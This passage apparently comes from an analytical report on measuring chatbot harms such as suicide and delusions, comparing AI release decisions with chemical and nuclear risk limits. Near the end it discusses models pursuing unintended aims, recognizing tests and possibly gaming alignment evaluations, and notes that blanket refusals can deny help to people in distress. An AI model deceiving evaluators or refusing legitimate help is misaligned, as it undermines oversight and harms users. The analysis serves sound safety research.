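If ChatGPT changed its users' suicide risk by 1% in either direction, the number who die by suicide each year would change by about 712. That change is tiny compared with the uncertainty about how many would die by suicide without ChatGPT, so a raw count of suicides among users could not show whether the chatbot did more harm than good.

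Individual cases don't reveal the difference either. The 71,200 expected deaths are about a tenth of the world's 727,000 suicides in 2021, so roughly one suicide in ten would involve a weekly ChatGPT user even if chatbots had no effect. If the risk rose by 1%, fewer than one in 100 of the users' deaths would be additional, and many of the other users who died might also have left distressing conversations. Even when a transcript shows that a reply was dangerous, it can't establish what the person would have done without that reply.

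Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot". PsyPost reports that the search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and that two researchers judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions. That is about one in 1,400 of all the patients, but it is not a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many of them used chatbots, and staff record such use only if they ask or the patient mentions it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, thinks most cases went undetected, but says the study does not establish that chatbots directly caused the harm.

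Other collections select cases even more strongly. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 reports from people who chose to describe harm to themselves or someone close to them, including four second-hand accounts of suicide. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* analyzes 71 news articles about 36 cases and finds that coverage favors the worst outcomes. Single causes are also rare. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors describe a patient whose chatbot was one of several interacting influences and call for population studies to measure how often such harm occurs.

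The same problem affects evidence of safety. OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenage users stopped within five minutes of seeing a reminder to take a break, and cited this as a sign that its measures work. But some would have stopped anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison group who saw no reminder. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that chatbots are not an important cause of suicide because the US rate levelled off and fell modestly after 2018 while generative AI spread. This is some evidence against a large effect, but a 1% change would be hard to detect among everything else that affects the national rate, as would serious harm to a small group.

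### What to record about exposure

Developers' records cover only people who use their products. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. They found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health, and propose that health studies record AI use as routinely as they record diet and exercise. For each person, researchers would measure five things:

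- access to AI, including devices and technical skill
- which systems the person uses
- how often and for how long, and whether use is rising or falling
- the purpose, such as work, health advice or emotional support
- how dependent the person is on AI

Two people who use a chatbot for the same number of hours can face very different risks depending on what they use it for, as the rates by topic show for Claude. Parikh and colleagues also want records of the context of use, including the law, the platform's safety filters and the model's properties. An hour of use is a less stable dose than a milligram of a chemical because a chatbot's replies depend on the user and an update can change the exposure halfway through a study.

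Because people misjudge their own use, the researchers suggest checking questionnaires against logs from phones. They also call for independent access to companies' data and for registries of AI exposure, modeled on the networks that collect reports of drug side effects.

### Studies that could identify an effect

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. At least moderate depression affected 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of the rest, and after adjustment the daily users' odds were 1.29 times as high. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show whether AI use causes depression or depressed people turn to AI. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86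 points higher. The difference between these two groups is well within the margin of error, but the survey gives no sign that depression keeps rising with the dose.

Following people over time helps to establish whether AI use or depression came first. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used target trial emulation, which analyses observational data as if they came from a trial, comparing people with different exposures and adjusting for earlier differences. People who used AI at least several times a week ended 0.18 points lower on the depression scale than the others (95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher). A large average effect is therefore unlikely among those studied.

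The result is weaker evidence about rare harm, because an average can hide severe effects on a few people. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and people who became very unwell may have been less likely to return. The data also end in January 2025, before the release of the models that many people now use.

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of a more vulnerable group, people aged 13 to 17 with no diagnosis of depression. Researchers would track their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and phone logs, and count new episodes of depression. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships. Even so, teenagers who are already becoming depressed may seek out chatbots, and any effect might come from chatbot use replacing sleep or time with other people.

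Randomized trials avoid this problem, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that they are feasible for attachment and wellbeing. A trial measuring suicide would need an enormous number of participants. The table gives sample sizes calculated from the global suicide rate using the standard formula, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| True effect on suicide risk | People needed in each group for one year |
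|---|---|
| Doubles it | 260,000 |
| Raises it by 10% | 18.5 million |
| Raises it by 1% | 1.8 billion |

Counting suicide attempts would make a rise easier to detect, since WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* indicates that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide. If the attempt rate were 20 times the death rate and each attempt involved a different person, detecting a 10% rise would take about 920,000 people per group. Only national health records or a developer's own users could provide groups that large.

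Natural experiments can use both. A company often releases a feature in some countries before others, and researchers can compare how an outcome changes in each:

effect = change where the feature arrived − change where it had not yet arrived

Suppose hospital visits for self-harm fall from 200 to 190 per 100,000 people in countries that receive a new safeguard, and from 200 to 196 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the safeguard is a fall of 6 per 100,000, because visits also fell by 4 in countries without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that visits would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the safeguard. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applied it to a writing tool that the petition site Change.org gave to the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before Australia. In that study, the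 tool changed outputs but not outcomes, so researchers need to measure both.

Service failures and model withdrawals also create natural experiments. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines how people react when AI companions are disrupted. Because losing a companion can itself cause distress, a rise in distress after a shutdown would not prove that the companion had been good or bad for its users.

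### Harm prevented

Conversations that harm some people may help others. Perlis and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which people benefited from a chatbot built to discuss mental health symptoms. The Danish records included patients who used chatbots to understand their illness or to feel less lonely. Østergaard, however, is unimpressed by the trials so far and doubts that a chatbot should replace a trained therapist. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a workshop primer, lists as one of the workshop's assumptions, not its findings, that chatbots could play a large role in meeting therapeutic needs.

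An assessor who wants the overall effect has to subtract:

net harm = harm caused − harm prevented

Suppose, for illustration, that replies to the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning cause 60 suicide attempts a week and prevent 120. If the developer made the model refuse to discuss suicide at all, and this removed both effects, there would be 60 more attempts a week. A grader that checks only for harmful content would still score the change as an improvement, because the harmful-output rate for these conversations would fall to zero.

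Refusing may also do harm. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that an abrupt referral to a helpline can frustrate people who already know about it and wanted something else. A test can allow for this by also counting replies that miss a chance to help, as OpenAI's standard partly does by including guidance towards support. The net figure is still not enough, because a chatbot injures different people from the ones it helps. In the example, a safeguard that prevented the 60 attempts while keeping the help would be better than either the original model or the refusal. If a developer published only the net figure, outsiders would have no way to know about those 60 attempts.

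## How much risk is acceptable, and how a release decision would use the number

A developer who has estimated how many people a model will injure still has to decide whether that is too many. US regulators have faced the same decision about cancer-causing chemicals since the 1950s. Some laws allow no risk, while others let officials accept risks below a certain size. AI developers have mostly taken a third approach and set limits on what a model can do.

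### Zero tolerance

The Delaney Clause of 1958 bars cancer-causing food additives at any dose. As chemists found traces of carcinogens in more products, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looked for ways to disregard the smallest risks. It approved two dyes whose risks it considered trivial. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one at no more than one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court reluctantly ruled that the version of the clause for dyes had no exception even for a risk that small.

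The Delaney Clause conflicted with other laws on pesticides. The EPA could permit a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops if its benefits outweighed its risks, but the clause appeared to ban the same pesticide in processed food, so a residue could be legal on a tomato but illegal in tomato paste. The EPA tried to keep four such pesticides, arguing that their risks were negligible, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that the law did not allow this. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, but it still covers additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism behind them does not occur in people.

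There is still a good case for zero tolerance. Because a ban needs no dose-response curve, a company can't weaken it by arguing for a more favorable curve. A dye that only brightens food has little benefit to weigh against even a small risk, and manufacturers can usually replace it. And if the linear no-threshold model is right, any dose permitted in a large enough population will cause some cancers among people who never agreed to the risk.

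Zero tolerance is harder to apply to a language model because no test can show that a rate is zero. By the rule of three, even a billion clean replies are consistent with a rate as high as three in a billion. A developer who insisted on proof of zero would never release anything. A developer can still apply zero tolerance as a rule of conduct by forbidding a kind of output, such as sexual images of children, and fixing every case it finds, without claiming that the rate is zero.

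### "Safe" does not mean "risk-free"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, once assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, a component of gasoline that causes leukemia at high exposures, and lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

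In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA had to find a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapour might well be. He left OSHA to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant. Only two other justices joined this passage, but OSHA later used one in a thousand as a benchmark.

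By one estimate in the case, the stricter limit would have saved two lives every six years among 30,000 workers, or about 5 per 10,000 workers over a 45-year career. The Court objected that OSHA's policy made it irrelevant whether such a risk was significant, but did not decide that question itself.

### The EPA's two numbers

The EPA adopted numerical limits for cancer risk in 1989, again because of benzene. Two years earlier, a court had ordered it to set air pollution standards in two steps. It first had to decide what risk was acceptable on health grounds alone. It then had to set a standard with an "ample margin of safety", and could consider cost and technology at that stage. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) attached a number to each step:

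1. The agency would presume that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, was acceptable for the most exposed person. It calculated this risk for someone who breathes the highest modelled concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years.
2. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million.

The EPA treats a risk of 1 in 10,000 as a starting point, not a rigid limit. It also considers the strength of the evidence, the uncertainty of the estimates and the number of people at each level of risk, so it can reject a lower risk or accept a higher one.

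The agency had also considered a limit on population risk, under which a group of benzene sources would be acceptable if it caused no more than one cancer case a year. It did not adopt that limit, but it kept the expected number of cases as a factor, because a low individual risk could still be unacceptable if it affected enough people.

Two of its decisions show how the procedure worked. Emissions from plants making ethylbenzene and styrene gave the most exposed person a cancer risk of 2 in 100,000 and were expected to cause one case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost about $200,000 a year, or $60 million for each case prevented even if they had removed all the remaining risk. The EPA did not require these controls. For benzene storage tanks, the most exposed person's risk may have been as high as 4 in 10,000, so the agency required controls that would reduce it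 to 3 in 100,000.

### When individual and population risk disagree

The table compares two invented hazards.

| Hazard | People exposed | Lifetime risk to each | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter beside a village | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 |
| Trace contaminant in a national food supply | 300 million | 1 in a million | 4.3 |

A limit of 1 in 10,000 on individual risk would rule out the smelter and allow the contaminant, while a limit of one case a year across the population would do the opposite. People who favor the individual limit usually argue that it is unfair for anyone to bear a much greater risk than others because of where they live. People who favor the population limit want to prevent as many cases as possible, whoever the victims are. More data would not settle this disagreement, so the choice between the limits belongs to risk management.

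*Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) examined how US agencies had handled the two kinds of risk in 132 decisions about carcinogens. In the 58 decisions with estimates of both individual risk and population size, agencies were not clearly more likely to act when more people were exposed. But the level of individual risk at which they acted depended on the expected number of deaths, as the table shows.

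| Exposure | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| Few expected deaths | about 4 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Whole US population | about 3 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million |

These findings are compatible because expected deaths depend on both individual risk and population size. A large population at negligible risk may have fewer expected deaths than a small one at high risk. Between the two levels in each row, agencies mostly decided based on cost and acted if saving a life cost less than about $2 million. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) also take the review as evidence that population size and cost influenced decisions about smaller risks.

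These estimates often overstated the number of deaths. For almost a third of them, agencies had multiplied the highest individual risk by the whole population, as if everyone were as exposed as the person at greatest risk. Nearly all the decisions behind the table date from the Reagan administration, so the pattern shows what one government tolerated, which is weak evidence of how much risk anyone should tolerate.

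### Objections to numerical limits

Someone who sets a limit before seeing the results will find it harder to explain away a bad result. A numerical limit also lets a developer get credit for making a model safer, even if some harmful outputs remain.

Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, thought such numbers were falsely precise. Bogen's essay in Elicitation quotes his complaint about "massive overcomplication and overabstraction". He feared that ever more refined estimates would become a permanent reason to delay action on harms already visible, and that risk assessment would merely turn a political fight into a technical one.

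The history of benzene regulation supports Nader on delay. The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit of 1 part per million in 1980. OSHA then estimated the risk and set the same limit in 1987, and people worked under a weaker one for the seven years between. However, the Court had not required a precise estimate, and Stevens wrote that OSHA could rely on the best available evidence, make cautious assumptions and act before anyone died. A regulator can reduce delay by setting a deadline and a provisional limit that applies until better estimates arrive.

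Bogen answers the political objection with the Red Book's separation of the estimate from the decision. Someone still has to choose the curve and the grader, but critics can challenge those choices separately from the limit.

Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, objected that the numbers leave out much of what people mean by risk. Sandman (1994), in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, reports a correlation of only about 0.2 between the harm a hazard does and the public concern about it, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Sandman (1998) calls the death rate "hazard" and everything else the public counts as part of a risk "outrage". Outrage increases when people did not choose a risk, cannot control it, bear more of it than others or distrust those in charge. Sandman (2001) adds that people treated fairly and honestly are much less likely to overestimate small hazards.

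Sandman called quantitative risk assessment the best tool for deciding how big a hazard is, but he wanted public concerns considered from the start. Some of those concerns are good reasons for a stricter limit. For example, there is more reason to set one for a child whose school requires a chatbot than for an adult who chooses one for work, even if their chances of injury are equal. Outrage is a less reliable guide to how common a harm is, and Bogen accepts that it can draw resources away from harms with better evidence.

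Caution can also distort risk estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser observe in *The Perils of Prudence* that when one set of assumptions gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gives 1 in 10,000, most agencies use the higher figure even if it is much less likely to be right. If officials are more cautious about some hazards than others, they may spend money on the wrong ones. A developer can avoid this by reporting both a best estimate and an upper limit, and saying which one it compares with the acceptable level.

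### What AI developers use instead

Most leading developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is whether the model meaningfully helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. Like a pass-fail test, such a threshold identifies a hazard without measuring the risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from a limit on risk. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above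 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues do not think that developers can yet estimate AI risks well enough to base decisions on risk limits alone. They recommend that a developer first choose an acceptable risk, then work out which capabilities would exceed it and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. The developer would make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. They expect risk limits to make spending on safety more consistent and motivated reasoning harder, but warn that developers would also have a reason to produce low estimates. They want regulators to set the limits eventually, because a company has less legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear.

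Developers have been slow to define how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its policy promises. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) still found that thresholds were mostly qualitative or based on capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists deciding which risks to accept as one of the stages with unresolved problems.

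Several developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools. This makes sense if the baseline is a world without such models. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could slip if each developer compares its model with its competitors' models. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, the tenth release could be 2.6 times as risky as the model that started the series, even if every developer followed its own rule.

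New laws have set more specific thresholds for the severity of harm, but no limit on its probability. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, for example, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to a single event causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition would miss a chatbot that injured hundreds of people one at a time, because no single event would be large enough.

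The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers large-scale "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to estimate and model these risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods. Developers also agree to state in advance how they will judge whether each risk is acceptable, and to proceed only if it is. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, later improvements in the model's abilities and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not set a numerical limit on risk or specify the size of the margin. A developer could base the margin on how far its past forecasts fell short, as in the calculation for GPT-5.4.

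### A worked decision

The illustrative service has 100 million users and produces 1,000 harmful outputs a day, or 365,000 a year. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of them causes a serious injury. This fraction is invented, since nobody has measured it. Then

365,000 × 1/1,000 = 365 injuries a year

365 / 100 million users = 3.65 injuries per million users a year

3.65 per million × 70 years = about 256 per million, or 2.6 in 10,000

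The table sets these results beside the limits from other fields.

| Benchmark | Limit | The service |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, presumed acceptable for the most exposed person | 100 in a million over a lifetime | 256 in a million for an average user |
| EPA, goal for as many people as possible | 1 in a million over a lifetime | 256 in a million |
| Population limit that the EPA did not adopt | 1 case a year | 365 cases a year |
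| UK nuclear industry, unacceptable | above 100 in a million a year | 3.65 in a million a year |
| UK nuclear industry, broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million a year | 3.65 in a million a year |

The service's risk exceeds all three EPA figures but falls between the two UK ones. The EPA and the UK regulator both use 1 in 10,000, but the EPA applies it to a lifetime and the UK regulator to a single year. Someone exposed to the highest risk the UK regulator tolerates for 70 years would have about a 70 in 10,000 chance of dying from it. A developer who says a risk is "below 1 in 10,000" therefore has to state the period.

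None of these limits was designed for chatbots. The EPA's limits are for cancer, while a serious injury from a chatbot could range from a short hospital stay to death. A higher limit could be justified for chatbots because users choose them and may benefit from them, whereas neighbours of a benzene plant gain little from its emissions. But the EPA compares its limit with a cautious estimate for the most exposed person, and the figure for the service is an average, so comparing that figure with the EPA's limit makes the service look safer than it is. Someone who sends 100 messages a day instead of ten has a lifetime risk of 26 in 10,000, assuming the same risk per message.

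### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Injuries a year | Risk to an average user over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 365 | 2.6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 harmful outputs injures someone | 37 | 0.26 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 harmful outputs injures someone | 3,650 | 26 in 10,000 |
| The real harmful-output rate is four times the forecast | 1,460 | 10 in 10,000 |
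| The grader caught only one in five harmful outputs | 1,825 | 13 in 10,000 |
| People use the service for 10 years instead of 70 | 365 | 0.37 in 10,000 |

The average user's risk meets the EPA's first limit if no more than about 1 in 2,600 harmful outputs causes an injury. The assumed figure of 1 in 1,000 is less than three times as high, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower than assumed. The developer would therefore learn more about whether the service meets the limit by studying what users do after receiving a harmful output than by measuring the harmful-output rate more precisely.

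Whether the service meets the limit also depends on the assumed years of use. Nobody will use the same model for 70 years, but people may use its successors for that long. If each model gets its own allowance of 1 in 10,000, someone who uses 20 models over a lifetime could face a total risk of 20 in 10,000. An annual limit avoids this problem. The EPA's lifetime limit, spread evenly over 70 years, is 1.4 in a million a year, and the service also exceeds that by a factor of 2.6.

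### Release, limit, improve or wait

The service would fail the first of the EPA's two steps unless the developer could justify a higher limit. The developer could then release the model anyway, release it to a few people, add a safeguard or wait. To compare these options, the developer also needs to know how harmful the current model is, because people will keep using it in the meantime.

Suppose the developer could build a filter in one month that would block 80% of the new model's harmful outputs. Without the filter, the new model produces 1 harmful output per million messages. The table gives the expected injuries in the first year if the current model produces either 2 or 0.5 harmful outputs per million messages.

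| Option | Current model at 2 per million | Current model at 0.5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 365 | 365 |
| Release to 1% of users for three months, then to everyone | 455 | 320 |
| Wait six months, then release unchanged | 548 | 274 |
| Wait one month for the filter, then release | 128 | 82 |
| Release now and add the filter after a month | 97 | 97 |

Waiting for the filter leads to about 30 more injuries if the current model is more harmful than the new one, but prevents about 15 if the current model is less harmful. A developer who considered only the new model's risk would miss this difference. Comparing a new model with the one it replaces is a legitimate use of marginal risk, as long as a fixed limit also keeps the standard from slipping from one release to the next.

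The table makes a limited release look poor because it assumes that the forecast is correct. If the true rate were ten times the forecast, a full release would injure about 900 people in three months, and a release to 1% of users would injure about nine. The million people in the trial would send around 900 million messages, enough to measure the rate of harmful outputs well. But nine injuries among a million people would be almost impossible to distinguish from background risk, so the developer would still have to rely on harmful outputs as a warning. A limited release is most useful for a model with new tools, where past forecasts have been least accurate.

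If the filter also wrongly blocks one harmless message in 1,000, it will refuse a million of them a day to stop 800 harmful outputs. Some of those refusals may deny help to people in distress. If the filter costs $100 million a year and prevents 292 injuries, each injury prevented costs about $340,000. That is well below the $2 million per life at which agencies acted in the 1980s, though many injuries are less serious than a death.

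With the filter, the average user's lifetime risk falls to about 0.5 in 10,000, which meets the EPA's first limit. Someone who sends 100 messages a day still faces a risk of about 5 in 10,000. The developer could add protections for heavy users or argue that they accept the risk knowingly, and it should publish whichever reason it relies on. On these figures, a reasonable decision would be to release the model with the filter, and to release it a month earlier without the filter only if the current model is clearly worse. This decision covers only injuries to one person at a time, so an output that could kill thousands needs a separate test.

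### Checks after release

Stevens described monitoring as a backstop for limits based on imperfect estimates. If OSHA set a limit of 5 parts per million, he wrote, it could still require medical tests for workers exposed to less. The results would show whether the limit was too high and identify unusually sensitive workers before they suffered permanent damage.

A developer can check harmful outputs in the same way. Suppose it grades a random million replies a day from the unfiltered model, and people check every reply the grader flags. At the forecast rate, it should find about seven harmful outputs a week. If it investigates whenever it finds 14 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one week in 80. If the true rate has tripled, the first week's count will reach 14 about 96% of the time. With the filter on, the expected count drops to between one and two a week, so the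 developer would have to grade about five times as many replies for the same sensitivity. Before release, it should choose the trigger and decide what to do if the count reaches it, such as restoring the earlier model.

Injuries are much harder to monitor. Even if all 365 were suicides, they would add only about 4% to the roughly 8,900 suicides expected each year among 100 million people at the global rate, and detecting that increase could take years. Until then, the fraction of harmful outputs that cause injury remains an assumption. The developer should publish that assumption with the release decision and set a date for reviewing it.

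## Where the comparison with chemicals fails

The risk figures for the illustrative service are based on three assumptions that make harmful outputs much like traces of a pollutant: users receive them by accident, failures are independent, and no single output does much damage. Any of these can be wrong for a language model. Models also change faster than chemicals do, and their outputs are a form of speech, which people have reasons to want.

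### People who seek the harmful output

Nobody tries to drink more of a contaminant, but some people want a harmful output and keep trying until they get one. Suppose 1,000 of the service's 100 million users want help with a crime. Each makes 100 attempts a day, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. Together they receive about 100 harmful outputs a day, which raises the service's total from 1,000 to 1,100 and its harmful-output rate from 1 to 1.1 per million. If the attempts are independent, about 95% of these people will succeed at least once within a month. If the developer then cut harmful outputs in ordinary conversations by 10%, the overall rate would return to 1 per million with no effect on the misuse.

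A developer can deal with this by assessing ordinary use and deliberate misuse separately. Chemical law makes a similar split, with limits on residues in food for ordinary exposure and other rules on who can buy the ingredients of explosives. Williams and colleagues likewise supplement replayed conversations with stress tests for situations that rarely arise in real traffic.

For the misuse assessment, security analysts already have a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). In simplified form, it estimates

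expected loss = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

In FAIR, a method for putting numbers on cyber risk, analysts give each term in the calculation a range of plausible values and combine the ranges by simulation. Jackson and colleagues consider FAIR the most mature method of this kind, but warn that such methods assume human attackers whose abilities stay fairly stable, an assumption that capable models undermine.

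Unlike chemicals, attackers also respond to defenses. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request or switch to another model. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An estimate of misuse will therefore be much less certain than an estimate for ordinary traffic, which is another reason to report the two separately.

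### One flaw can reach every user

All the users of a service share the same model, so a faulty update can raise the risk for everyone at once. To calculate how much more the daily number of harmful outputs then varies, let n be the number of messages, μ the average probability of a harmful output, and ρ the correlation between any two messages, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then

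variance = nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each message contributes μ(1 − μ) to the variance by itself, and its correlation with the other n − 1 messages adds (n − 1)ρ times that amount. For a billion messages with μ at one in a million, the variance without correlation is about 1,000. A correlation of only 1 in 100 million adds ten times that amount, which brings the variance to about 11,000.

Such a correlation arises if the harmful-output rate drifts from day to day with a standard deviation of just 10% of its average. The table shows the effect of larger drifts.

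| Standard deviation of the daily rate, as a share of its average | Correlation (ρ) | Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation of the daily count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 11 | 105 |
| 50% | 1 in 4 million | 251 | 501 |
| 100% | 1 in 1 million | 1,001 | 1,000 |

Correlation also reduces how much a tester can learn from a large test. For estimating the long-run rate, n messages with correlation ρ give only as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 1 in 100 million, a billion messages from one day are equivalent to about 91 million independent ones, and no number of messages from that day could be equivalent to more than 100 million. A tester would learn more by sampling fewer messages on each of many days.

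The average number of harmful outputs per day doesn't show how many could occur on the worst day. Suppose one service produces 1,000 harmful outputs every day, while another produces 500 on most days and 500,000 on one day in 1,000. Their averages are almost the same, but a month-long trial of the second service would include no 500,000-output day 97% of the time.

Some flaws last much longer than a day. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap concerned known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

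Safeguards that share a weakness can also fail together. Suppose a model answers one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a filter misses one in 100 harmful replies. If the two fail independently, one request in 100,000 gets through. But if developers trained both on the same examples, the filter might miss half of the model's harmful replies, and one request in 2,000 would get through. Jackson and colleagues point out that simple risk models often leave out such dependence. Bayesian networks can include it because they base the probability of each event on the events that lead to it, but experts find it hard to supply reliable probabilities.

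One faulty update can cause many harmful outputs at once, just as one contaminated batch of food or medicine can harm many people. Food and drug companies test for contaminated batches and recall them. A developer can withdraw a faulty update from its own service much faster than a food company can remove a product from shops. It can also release updates to a few users first, keep the previous version ready, and report the rate of harmful outputs on the worst day alongside the average. Correlated failures therefore require additional figures and precautions, but a rate is still useful.

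### When one output could contribute to a catastrophe

Suppose the service also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year, fewer than the 365 serious injuries a year in the worked decision, yet few people would consider the disaster the smaller problem. The 1 in 10,000 figure is also a guess that we cannot check against experience. Ten years without a disaster would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, just as ten healthy animals rule out only high rates of illness.

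Engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into steps. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers then estimate how likely each failure or error is and combine these estimates into a probability for the disaster. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works only if engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail, and that engineers cannot do so for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative.

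Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of what a developer provides instead. One part covers misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment should cause little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes. These are judgments about likelihood, not rates measured in user traffic. Anthropic also lists reasons they could be wrong, such as sudden changes in behavior as models grow, or models recognizing tests more often than it believes.

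METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Judging the risk low because the models have limited abilities is like calling a chemical safe because it is weak, except that each new model may be stronger.

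The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, saying that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic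 risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

A toxicologist who doubts a benchmark dose can refit the curve to the published animal counts, but outsiders can't recheck these judgments in a similar way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) sees this as a more basic problem than finding auditors. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Good results on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to do well on those tests.

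Despite these difficulties, measuring a rate of harm still makes sense for ordinary replies. A chemical plant has to meet limits on its daily emissions and also plan for explosions, without averaging the two risks. A developer can likewise set a rate limit for common harms and require separate evidence about catastrophes, such as tests of dangerous abilities, barriers that would stop a dangerous output from being useful, and reviews by outsiders with enough access. Decisions about catastrophes will still depend much more on judgment than decisions about common harms.

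### Counting what agents do

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or editing files. One user message can start a long run, and Williams and colleagues note that a typical run can involve hundreds of actions. If each of 300 actions had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance for the whole task would be 0.3%. Independence is also doubtful here, because an agent that misunderstands its situation may act on the same mistake many times.

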